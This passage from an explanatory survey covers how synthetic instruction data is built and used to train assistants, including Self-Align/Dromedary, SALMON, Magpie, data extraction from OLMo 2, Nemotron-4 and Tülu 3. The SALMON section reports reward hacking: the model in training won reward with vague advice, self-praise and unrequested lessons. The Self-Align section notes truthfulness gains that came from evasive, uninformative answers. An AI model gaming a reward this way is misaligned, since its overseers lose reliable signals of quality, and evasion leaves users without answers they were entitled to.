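By the first measure, rewriting helped more than filtering, and rewritten pages beat answers that Llama-2-70B-chat gave from memory. By the second, both advantages nearly vanished, and ChatGPT's conversations with real users scored higher. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the length-controlled figures are close and may favour models trained on GPT-4's outputs. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, the rewritten but unfiltered data led ShareGPT by 21.54 to 19.14, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. The symphony example is perhaps a better argument for keeping the page, since win rates don't measure whether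 the date is right.

Rewriting also reintroduces a teacher model. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-2-70B-chat, which was trained with 1.4 million human-annotated examples, and got worse data when they used a smaller chat model or one trained only on the seed examples. Jiang reversed the order by having a model draft an answer to the predicted instruction and then correct the draft using the web page.

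### Without seeds, and at the scale of pretraining

Cycle-Instruct (2025) works without a seed set. It splits raw text into paragraphs, treating those with a question mark as questions and the rest as answers. The base model cleans up both. One copy of the model then writes answers to the questions, and a second copy learns to recover the original questions from those answers. The second copy also writes questions for the answer paragraphs, and the first learns to recover the paragraphs from those questions.

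Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40,000 pieces of text from WikiHow. The base model averaged 47.1 over four benchmarks, the best of six backtranslation runs with seeds averaged 49.6, and Cycle-Instruct averaged 51.1. A model trained on pairs that GPT-4o mini had completed averaged 51.0. The backtranslation runs are a weak baseline, though, because they left out self-curation, which was essential to Humpback. Several of the other "unlabelled" collections were existing instruction datasets with one side of each pair removed, and a paragraph from Alpaca-GPT4 is far easier to use than a raw web page.

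Other recent work checks whether instructions fit their documents. *HSS-Synth* (2026), which generates data for the humanities and social sciences, has a model answer each backtranslated instruction and keeps the pair only if the answer is consistent with the original document. *BridgeAlign* (2026) applies a similar check to preference data. This is stricter than a score out of five, but a model can't reproduce a document from a short question unless it already knows the contents. The symphony page would have failed for that reason. BridgeAlign's instructions therefore specify the genre and length, summarise the content and outline the structure, which few real users would do.

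Copyright is another reason to start from documents. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model with under two billion parameters, trained only on data its developers had permission to use. This restriction ruled out many existing instruction sets and left little instruction data in Danish. The developers used the natural structure of documents to make their own, for example by turning book descriptions into summarising tasks and encyclopedia articles into questions and answers.

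The largest version of the idea replaces pretraining. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned about 18 million real queries into templates such as "Compare and contrast [entity A] and [entity B]". A search system matches templates to documents, and a small model fills in the blanks and picks out the answer. About half of the finished instructions use templates from GooAQ, a collection of search questions. At least 80% of each answer has to be text copied from the document. To save computing, the model writes only the first and last words of an excerpt, and a program copies the rest. A judge model then removes pairs that score below 4 out of 5. The final dataset has over a billion demonstrations, and people wrote most of the words in both the instructions and the answers.

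Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. On MixEval, a set of questions from many benchmarks, the model trained on these demonstrations scored 33.0%. A model with ordinary pretraining on the same documents scored 24.0%, and one trained on questions and answers made from them by an earlier method scored 27.1%. The 5.9-point lead over the earlier method is more informative than the lead over ordinary pretraining, because the model with ordinary pretraining had no fine-tuning and so no practice at answering questions. Patel and colleagues credit the 5.9-point lead partly to templates that came from real users.

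## Self-Align: answers generated under sixteen written principles

Humpback learned what an assistant's answer looks like from 3,200 human demonstrations, and Alpaca learned it from text-davinci-003. Three months before Humpback, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to train an assistant without either source in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They wrote 16 principles for a good answer, had the base model LLaMA 65B answer questions with those principles in its prompt, and then trained LLaMA on its own answers. They called the method Self-Align and the resulting assistant Dromedary.

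Self-Align was meant to avoid a weakness of Alpaca and Vicuna, which both depend on a teacher model that people had already aligned at great expense. Because Self-Align starts from a base model, it would still work for a developer who had no such teacher or didn't want to copy one.

### The four stages

In the first stage, LLaMA generated 267,597 instructions by running the Self-Instruct loop from the usual 175 seed tasks. The team also wanted questions that a language model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, so they wrote 20 examples, each with a topic and a type. For instance, "Who will win the presidential election in 2028?" has the topic "Election" and the type "Questions that require knowledge of future events". LLaMA generated new topics for each type and then questions to fit, which added 99,121 instructions. Sun and colleagues call this red-teaming, which usually means attacking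 a model to expose its faults, though none of their 20 examples is a request for help with anything harmful.

In the second stage, LLaMA answers the questions. Its prompt describes an assistant codenamed Watson and lists the 16 principles. The first is to discourage illegal, immoral or harmful activity, but most of the others concern reliability and presentation. Principle 7 is to admit a lack of knowledge, principle 8 is to recite relevant passages from sources such as Wikipedia, and principle 12 is that Watson's knowledge ends in 2021.

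Five worked examples follow. In one, the user asks who the US president is in 2025. Before the answer, the team wrote "internal thoughts" for Watson: the question is about 2025, Watson's knowledge ends in 2021, so principles 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge) apply. The answer is that Watson can't predict who will be president in 2025, that Joe Biden was president when its knowledge ended, and that the user should check a current source.

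A program adds one generated question to the end of this prompt, and LLaMA continues the pattern by writing thoughts and then an answer. The program doesn't specify which principles apply, so LLaMA has to select them. After filtering, 258,878 of the 366,718 questions had a usable answer.

In the third stage, "principle engraving", the team deleted the principles, the worked examples and the internal thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the remaining questions and answers. A suitable answer to the question about 2028 would teach LLaMA to reply that it can't predict the winner, even without principle 12 in the prompt. The training examples still opened with part of the prompt, a short description of Dromedary as a helpful, ethical and reliable assistant.

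The engraved model's answers were too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without answering the question. The long prompt may have contributed to the brevity. It took up about 1,800 tokens of LLaMA's limited context, so the team capped each response, including its thoughts, at 256 tokens. In the fourth stage, "verbose cloning", they gave the engraved model a new prompt describing a version of Dromedary that specialises in long, detailed answers. They collected 358,777 of these answers and trained the original LLaMA on them to produce the final Dromedary.

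### How training replaces the prompt

Context distillation means training a model to behave without a prompt the way that it, or another model, behaves with one. Sun and colleagues use the term only for the fourth stage, but engraving the principles works the same way. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues trace the idea to work by Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Charlie Snell and colleagues in 2022.

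Let $c$ be the principles and worked examples, and $x$ the question. Leaving aside the thoughts and the filtering, the base model writes each answer $y$ with both in view:

$$y \sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

Training then applies the ordinary SFT loss to the pair $(x, y)$, without $c$. Suppose LLaMA declines to predict the 2028 winner 80% of the time with the principles in its prompt and 5% of the time without them. Most of the training answers to such questions are then refusals, and training raises the 5% towards 80%. Because training changes the parameters that the model uses for every request, the behaviour can last after the prompt is removed, which frees much of the context that the prompt took up.

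Training can work better than prompting. Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model beat the prompted LLaMA on alignment benchmarks, and they suggest that training directly on good answers generalises. Ye and colleagues found the same effect with prompts for answering medical questions and for recognising harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 68.4% of the medical questions correctly with no special prompt, 72.2% with the prompt, and 75.2% after context distillation, without the prompt. The distilled model beat the prompted one in all six combinations of model and task. However, the training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so part of the advantage may come from practice with that kind of question.

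Self-Align's students learn from answers that the prompted model wrote, but in use they have to continue from their own words, including their own mistakes. In the method that Ye and colleagues propose, the student writes each answer itself, without the prompt. A teacher that does have the prompt then gives its own probabilities for every next token, and training minimises the average gap between the two models:

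$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $s_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token at position $t$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. For example, if there are only two possible next tokens, and the student gives each 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. This version raised the medical score to 76.7%.

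If a model has absorbed a prompt, showing it the prompt again should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Returns* with 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that had been right without it. The usual loss trains the student only without the prompt, so it doesn't keep the student's behaviour stable when the prompt returns. Adding a penalty for differences between the student's behaviour with and without the prompt made these reversals less common in 12 of the 14 combinations. Dromedary may not have this fault, because the study used the newer kind of training, but developers who repeat trained-in rules in a prompt can't assume that the repetition is harmless.

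### What "fewer than 300 lines" leaves out

Sun and colleagues say that Self-Align needs fewer than 300 lines of human annotation: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. They compare this with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT and 52,000 for Alpaca. But a model wrote Alpaca's 52,000, so the human work Self-Align avoids relative to Alpaca is the feedback used to train that model.

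The count omits 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that taught Dromedary to identify itself. It also omits the prompts for generating topics and long answers, and any trial and error in writing the principles. A "line" can also be long, since one worked example is a whole conversation.

The team also drew on the principles of Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and Microsoft's Bing chatbot when writing the rules. Some of the team's worked answers begin "As an AI language model", and the one about the president gives September 2021 as the limit of the model's knowledge. Both details match ChatGPT at the time. The examples probably passed ChatGPT's style on to Dromedary's answers, even though ChatGPT didn't write those answers.

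### Less harm and more evasion

HHH Eval, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, has about 200 questions, roughly 50 in each of four categories. For each question, a model must pick the better of two answers.

| Category | LLaMA 65B | Alpaca 65B | Dromedary before lengthening | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
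| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement over LLaMA is in harmlessness, where the 20 points amount to about ten questions. Honesty rose by about one question. Both models were tested with a prompt in which Dromedary introduces itself and calls user safety its foremost objective. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't measure what Dromedary had learned to do without that reminder.

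The drop from 0.85 to 0.83 is part of what Sun and colleagues call the "verbose tax". Training on longer answers improved Dromedary's writing but made it worse at several multiple-choice tests. On this test the drop is only about four questions, mostly in the "other" category, so it could be due to chance.

The TruthfulQA task in which models write their own answers shows what kind of honesty Dromedary learned. An answer that admits ignorance counts as truthful but not informative.

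| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Alpaca 65B | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Dromedary before lengthening | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Dromedary, final | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Before the lengthening stage, Dromedary's answers were truthful 17 percentage points more often than LLaMA's, but both truthful and informative only four points more often. Most of the gain therefore came from answers that told the user little, as one would expect from principles about the limits of Watson's knowledge. Lengthening made the answers somewhat more informative but slightly less truthful. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers and has a fifth as many parameters as Dromedary, did much better on both measures.

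The team also report that Dromedary scored 69 on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, higher than GPT-4. They asked Dromedary whether each answer was true or false and ranked the answers by the result, whereas the usual method compares the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. GPT-4's score came from OpenAI's own report, so the comparison is weak evidence that Dromedary was better.

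On the 80 questions from Vicuna's evaluation, GPT-4 as judge preferred Dromedary to text-davinci-003 and Alpaca, but not to ChatGPT or Vicuna. To improve Dromedary's answers, the team added two example conversations to its prompt, one about a programming problem and one about renewable energy, and they also ran the comparison without these examples. GPT-4 rated Dromedary above Alpaca and Vicuna in coding and maths, but one of the published answers gives reason to be cautious about such ratings. When asked for a program to count how often a specific word occurs in a file, Dromedary wrote one that counts the word "specific".

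Sun and colleagues report two failures on questions almost the same as worked examples in the prompt for the second stage. One example is the question "who is Zhiqing Sun", about the paper's first author, and Watson answers that it doesn't have enough information. The final Dromedary invented a professor at Santa Cruz, born in 1966. In another example, Watson says it can't know the weather. When a user asked about the weather in New York, Dromedary began "Here is what I know about the weather in New York today" and recited the city's population and area. Principle 8 seems to have overridden principle 9, under which Watson can't give real-time information. Dromedary had learned the phrasing of the examples more reliably than when to use it.

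### SALMON: a reward model that reads principles

Constitutional AI also uses written rules, but applies them after the model has answered. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the model criticises its own response against a rule and then rewrites it, while in Self-Align the base model is given the rules in its prompt and chooses among them as it writes. Constitutional AI needs a model already trained on human feedback, since a base model is poor at criticising its own answers. But it can use any number of rules, because they don't all have to fit in one prompt, and Claude had at least 58 at the time.

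Constitutional AI then trains a reward model on an AI's preferences between responses. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, October 2023) adapts this step by including the principles in the reward model's input along with each response, so changing the text of the principles changes the scores. In the usual method, the principles guide the choice of the better response but are not part of the reward model's input.

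The reward model's training data comes from a model fine-tuned with Self-Align, which writes two responses to each prompt and compares them under each principle separately. Each training example includes a random selection of principles, and the one with the strongest preference determines which response is labelled better. If conciseness slightly favours response A and honesty strongly favours B, the label is B. Some principles are reversed, such as one that favours avoiding the task over addressing it. The reward model therefore has to use the principles and can't just learn which responses are good in general.

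During reinforcement learning, the student model learned to score well without being useful. It gave vague advice, praised its own answers and added unrequested lessons. The team wrote a new principle against each behavior instead of collecting new human preferences. In one test, they added a sentence of self-praise to mislead the reward model. It picked the better response 17.3% of the time with ordinary principles about helpfulness and 89.8% with the new ones. The same reward model had scored 56.3% before it was trained to use principles, so SALMON's own training caused part of the problem.

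The result was Dromedary-2, built on Llama 2 70B. It scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B. With Self-Align alone, it had already scored 6.91. On AlpacaEval, Meta's model scored higher, at 92.7% to Dromedary-2's 88.3%. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and the team left human evaluation for later. They also found that Dromedary-2 didn't need the lengthening stage, given improved worked examples and Llama 2's larger context.

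Sun and colleagues list the human supervision for Dromedary-2 as six worked examples and no preference annotations, and they claim to have confirmed that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback. But they first trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences collected by Anthropic. They used another 160,000 from a Stanford collection based on Reddit, which they call synthetic but Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) class as human preferences in *C3AI*. The instructions for the Self-Align stage also came from existing collections this time, including 90,000 from ShareGPT. Dromedary-2 is good evidence that written principles can steer a reward model, but it doesn't settle whether they can do so without human preferences.

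### Which principles matter?

The Self-Align paper lists removing individual principles as future work. The team did record which principles LLaMA cited in its thoughts, though a cited principle may not have changed the answer. LLaMA cited reasoning, step-by-step explanation and creativity for ordinary instructions, and reciting knowledge and balancing perspectives for the topic-guided questions.

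Sun and colleagues later compared sets of principles by training Llama 2 70B separately with one for helpfulness, one for honesty and one for harmlessness. Each set raised the matching HHH score by two or three points, or about one question. Emphasising harmlessness lowered the helpfulness score from 0.90 to 0.86. The base model already scored 0.86 overall before this training, slightly more than either version of Dromedary, so a better base model can raise this score as much as the 16 principles did.

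Kyrychenko and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of removing principles. They started with 58 principles for Constitutional AI and used a technique from psychological testing to group related ones and keep the most stable and informative. A model trained with the remaining 15 still did well on safety tests and kept its ability in reasoning and maths. Many of the 58 were evidently redundant, though the experiment doesn't show what any single principle contributes. Principles in positive form, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched people's preferences better than negative ones, but trained models followed the negative ones better. A principle's match with people's preferences may therefore not predict how well a model will follow it after training.

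More recent work uses longer rulebooks and starts from models that are already assistants. In *Specalign*, Wang and colleagues take rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models and combine 8 to 13 at a time. One model writes requests designed to provoke a violation, and another tries to answer within the rules. When the second model breaks a rule, the model being trained answers the same request with the rules in its prompt, and training makes this answer more likely relative to the violation. With 277 to 720 such pairs per set of rules, average compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. Unlike Self-Align, Specalign ranks the rules in case they conflict and uses violations as examples of what to avoid.

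No test that removes Self-Align's principles one at a time seems to have appeared since 2023. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. For each of the 16 principles, a full test would mean generating more than a quarter of a million answers and fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters.

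## Magpie, Nemotron and Tülu: generated data in full training recipes

Self-Align used 16 principles and a long prompt to get training answers from a base model. By 2024 anyone could download a finished assistant such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although Meta kept its training data private. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a model will produce demonstrations from an almost empty prompt. That year NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also published complete training recipes in which supervised fine-tuning on generated demonstrations is the first of several stages.

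### Magpie: one model writes both sides

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn. Software normally inserts the user's message after the first marker. Xu and colleagues left out this message, and Llama-3-Instruct wrote one that a user might have sent. When the model closed the turn, a program added the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model answered the request it had written.

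This works because an assistant still predicts the next token, as a base model does, and in its fine-tuning data a request always follows that first marker. Surprisingly, Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on models whose SFT loss covered only the responses. They suggest that a model keeps some implicit memory of the requests it has read, but they leave the question open.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated three million examples, called Magpie-Air, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated another million, called Magpie-Pro. At an estimated $0.12 per thousand examples for Magpie-Air and $1.10 for Magpie-Pro, the four million examples cost about $1,460, less than two and a half times the cost of Self-Instruct's far smaller dataset.

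Most of these examples were not used to train students in the main experiments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the quality of every request, and a reward model scored the answers. To find repeated requests, the team used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For the main Magpie-Pro set, they dropped repeats, requests rated below average and answers with very low rewards, then kept the 300,000 longest answers. They also kept 300,000 Magpie-Air examples under stricter rules. Filtering raised the Magpie-Pro student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.3 points, but by only 3.4 after a correction for length. Because LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, it's hard to say how much the filter improved the data.

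### Students against Meta's own assistant

All the students below started from the Llama-3-8B base model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 | – |
| Magpie-Air, unfiltered | 100,000 | 20.2 | 15.7 | – |
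| WildChat (real users' requests) | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 52.2 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Magpie-Pro with extra maths, code and reasoning | 450,000 | – | – | 63.1 |
| Meta's own data (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

The student model trained on Magpie-Pro beat Meta's assistant on AlpacaEval 2 by a margin that could be due to chance, but it lost on Arena-Hard and solved far fewer maths problems. More than half of the requests in Magpie-Pro are for information. To generate more maths examples, the team put a description of a maths tutor before the opening marker, and training on the extra examples closed much of the gap in maths.

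Xu and colleagues stress that they used 300,000 examples, while Meta had used over ten million. As with Alpaca, this comparison leaves out the teacher's own training. Magpie-Pro's teacher was the 70B model, so the 8B student did not outperform its teacher.

The comparison with Self-Instruct is fairer, since the same model wrote both datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute Magpie's 13-point lead to its more varied requests, because the Self-Instruct requests mostly followed the patterns of the seed tasks. The answers may also have contributed, as Self-Instruct's prompts include worked examples with short answers, while Magpie let the model answer in its usual style.

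The team also had Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer the Magpie-Air requests, and the student's length-controlled win rate fell from 22.7% to 15.0%. This drop eliminated nearly all of Magpie-Air's lead over WildChat, although the team concludes that Magpie depends little on which model writes the answers.

Magpie does less well on a wider set of tests. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) measured a Magpie 8B model at 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2, about twice the 24.2% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the Magpie model averaged only 49.3 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 62.9 for the Llama model, and scored 5.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers caution that many of the lowest scores come from failures to follow a test's format.

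### New data or recalled data?

Outsiders can't check whether Magpie's requests are new or recalled from Meta's private data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 13B, an Ai2 model whose 939,000 SFT examples are public. They gave the model the markers for the start of a text and for a user's turn, collected a million outputs, and searched the training set for the closest match to each.

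Searches for recalled training text usually compare characters. Levenshtein similarity is calculated by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from one. At the common threshold of 0.9, this measure found almost no recall in OLMo 2's outputs. But one output was a question with five options about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, and the training set contains the same question with mostly different wrong options. The similarity between the two is only 0.70, so the match falls below the threshold.

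Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector of length one, then took the dot product of the two vectors, which is 1 when they are identical. The pair of arithmetic questions scored 0.986. After reading examples at various scores, they set the threshold for recall at 0.95. They estimate that character matching misses at least 90% of the recalled data.

The share of outputs counted as recall depends on that threshold. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the average best match was 0.892, so a typical output falls below it. With only the start-of-text marker as the prompt, the average was 0.857. A high score also doesn't show whether an output is a recalled example or a new one of a very common type, though identical numbers in an arithmetic question make recall almost certain. Magpie's data is probably a mixture of recalled, altered and new requests.

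Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples that Gemini 2.5 had filtered and tidied. The resulting model averaged 49.7 over eight benchmarks, nearly matching the 50.9 of a model trained on the original data. Training on the extracted data gave a better score on GSM8K but a much worse one (50.3 against 66.2) on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "write exactly three paragraphs".

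They also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero repeated a training question on dividing polynomials word for word, and that many training questions had become more probable than they were under its base model. There was little reason to expect this, because Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't train the model to reproduce questions. The result fits Xu and colleagues' guess that a model can remember requests it never practised writing, although nobody has explained the mechanism.

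A model trained on an open assistant's output therefore learns partly from whoever wrote the assistant's training data. OLMo 2's data was a version of the Tülu 3 mixture, according to *mSFT* (2026), and GPT-4o wrote much of that mixture, so someone who extracts data from OLMo 2 is likely to collect some of GPT-4o's writing second-hand. The method requires control over the markers, which developers of closed models don't normally give to users.

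### Nemotron-4 340B: 20,000 human annotations

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an assistant with 340 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it with about 20,000 human-annotated examples and says that models generated over 98% of the data used after pretraining.

| Data | Examples | Source of the prompts | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | about 800,000 | Models, from a small set of seeds | Models |
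| General SFT | 200,000 | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, real users and existing datasets | Mixtral, then early versions of Nemotron; people for about 10,000 |
| Preference training, first stage (DPO) | 160,000 | Models, real users and maths datasets | Several early versions of Nemotron |
| Preference training, three further rounds (RPO) | 300,000 | The same kinds of source | The same kinds of source |
| HelpSteer2, for the reward model | 10,000 | – | People rated the responses |

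For the general data, Mistral AI's open model Mixtral listed topics and subtopics, wrote a question about each, and made the question more specific. A model then played both user and assistant for three turns, with a prompt that gave the user a personality. NVIDIA removed the simulated user's pleasantries, such as thanks, and used its reward model to discard weak dialogues.

An early checkpoint of Nemotron trained on data generated by Mixtral became a better assistant than Mixtral, and it then replaced Mixtral as the generator for the next round. NVIDIA concludes that a teacher model's ability does not limit its student's, though its report names Nemotron's base model, which was stronger than Mixtral's, as one of two causes of the improvement. The result fits the view that demonstrations mostly bring out what a base model can already do.

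The 98% figure is a share of examples, and it is a poor measure of how much influence the human data had. The 10,000 human ratings trained the reward model that screened the dialogues and ranked most of the later preference pairs. NVIDIA had first used an ordinary language model as the judge, but on pairs of responses that are hard to tell apart, it picked the better one only 54% of the time, compared with 87% for the reward model. Real users also wrote many of the prompts. NVIDIA thinks these were harder than the generated ones, because the reward model gave Mixtral's answers to them lower scores.

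The code SFT stage in NVIDIA's report used only generated data, and it raised accuracy on the HumanEval programming problems from 57.3% to 70.7%. This is the closest the report comes to isolating the effect of generated data, since it has no experiment that replaces generated responses with human ones. Some of the gain may come from learning the format of an answer. General SFT then lowered the score to 66.5%.

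### Tülu 3: 939,344 examples, source by source

Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released all the data. The table groups its SFT examples by origin.

| Source | Examples | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New "persona" data for maths, Python and precise instructions | 284,919 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python |
| Existing maths collections | 114,312 | People and models | Models |
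| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | People and models | Models |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | Models | Models |
| WildChat | 100,000 | Real users | GPT-4 |
| Aya, in many languages | 100,000 | People | People |
| FLAN v2 | 89,982 | People | People, mostly through research datasets |
| OpenAssistant, No Robots and hardcoded prompts | 16,872 | People | People |
| Science and table tasks | 15,000 | Mixed | Mixed |

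By this count, models wrote the responses in about three-quarters of the examples. Lambert and colleagues generally kept existing responses written by people or leading models, and had GPT-4o write new ones to replace those from weaker models. They left out ShareGPT because its users never agreed to have their conversations used for training.

For the persona data, GPT-4o received a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and wrote a problem to suit that person. Using about 250,000 different descriptions kept the problems varied. When GPT-4o wrote precise instructions, the prompt also included one of 33 hand-written examples. The team then searched the training prompts for overlaps with its benchmarks and removed 11.3% of one maths collection.

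They also retrained the 8B model with one part of the mixture missing.

| SFT data | Average of 12 | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

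The persona rows are the best test of wholly generated data, and most of their benefit is on one benchmark. Removing them lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points. Lambert and colleagues had built the persona instructions from the 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses, so the model had trained on the same types it was tested on. The roughly 220,000 persona maths problems had much less effect. Without the persona data, MATH fell by only 1.4 points and GSM8K rose slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8, although the researchers list GSM8K among the scores that dropped.

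The changes in the average are small but probably real, since five runs of the 8B model with different random seeds scored between 59.8 and 60.1. But removing the persona data also shrinks the training set by 30%, and the team found that more data generally helped, so the smaller size may explain part of the change. These experiments show which kinds of task a mixture needs, but not whether people or models should write the answers, because none of them compares a generated response with a human one to the same prompt.

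### Why later training obscures the effect

Both recipes continue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to one prompt. The standard loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model in training gives a response the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model, gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ scales the comparison, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The two models are identical when training starts, so the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers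 the loss to 0.63.

The generated demonstrations thus affect DPO through both its starting point and its reference. Tülu 3's SFT model also wrote some of the responses in the preference pairs. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), relies on answers that a program can check, as CoT-Self-Instruct does. These are the 8B model's scores after each stage.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
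|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The persona data raised the MATH score by 1.4 points at the SFT stage, and DPO then added 10.5. Nobody could infer the persona data's effect from the final score of 43.7. Later training can also reverse an earlier gain, and here it partly reversed the gain in safety.

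Later training can also make up for missing demonstrations. Lambert and colleagues removed the persona data only from SFT and measured the result right after that stage, before DPO and RLVR. Their DPO prompts include about 85,000 with precise constraints, and RLVR rewarded the model for meeting such constraints. A model trained without the persona data in SFT might therefore have regained much of the 19 points on IFEval during these later stages.

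Nemotron-4 340B has the same problem. Its IFEval score was 61.4 after SFT, 61.7 after DPO, and 78.2 after one round of RPO, a variant of DPO that takes into account how much better the reward model rates the chosen response than the rejected one. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of the best model trained on Magpie data from 25.1% to 50.1%.

A clean test of the generated demonstrations would run every training stage twice, with and without them. This would be hard for Nemotron-4, because models trained on such demonstrations also generated its preference data. Its base model had also been trained on some demonstrations, since NVIDIA mixed a small number of question-and-answer examples into the last trillion tokens of pretraining.

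### The recipes of 2025 and 2026

Ai2 kept the same order of stages in its next recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, that improved with each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. A longer run of reinforcement learning then produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Ai2 released a separate dataset for each stage. A second model, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers without writing out its reasoning. Its SFT data includes new examples of calling software functions, and its preference data encourages shorter answers.

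NVIDIA shifted more of its effort to reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, including mathematics, programming, search and software tool use, and then RLHF. It calls this the company's first attempt to scale up reinforcement learning at this point in training. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), scores on many benchmarks rose steadily during that stage, so the finished model's scores are even weaker evidence about its demonstrations than Tülu 3's are.

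The larger models, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also came with data for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and with the reward models NVIDIA used for RLHF. Nemotron 3.5 Super existed by November 2026. Mehta and Chen (2026) trained it further by reinforcement learning alone in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*.

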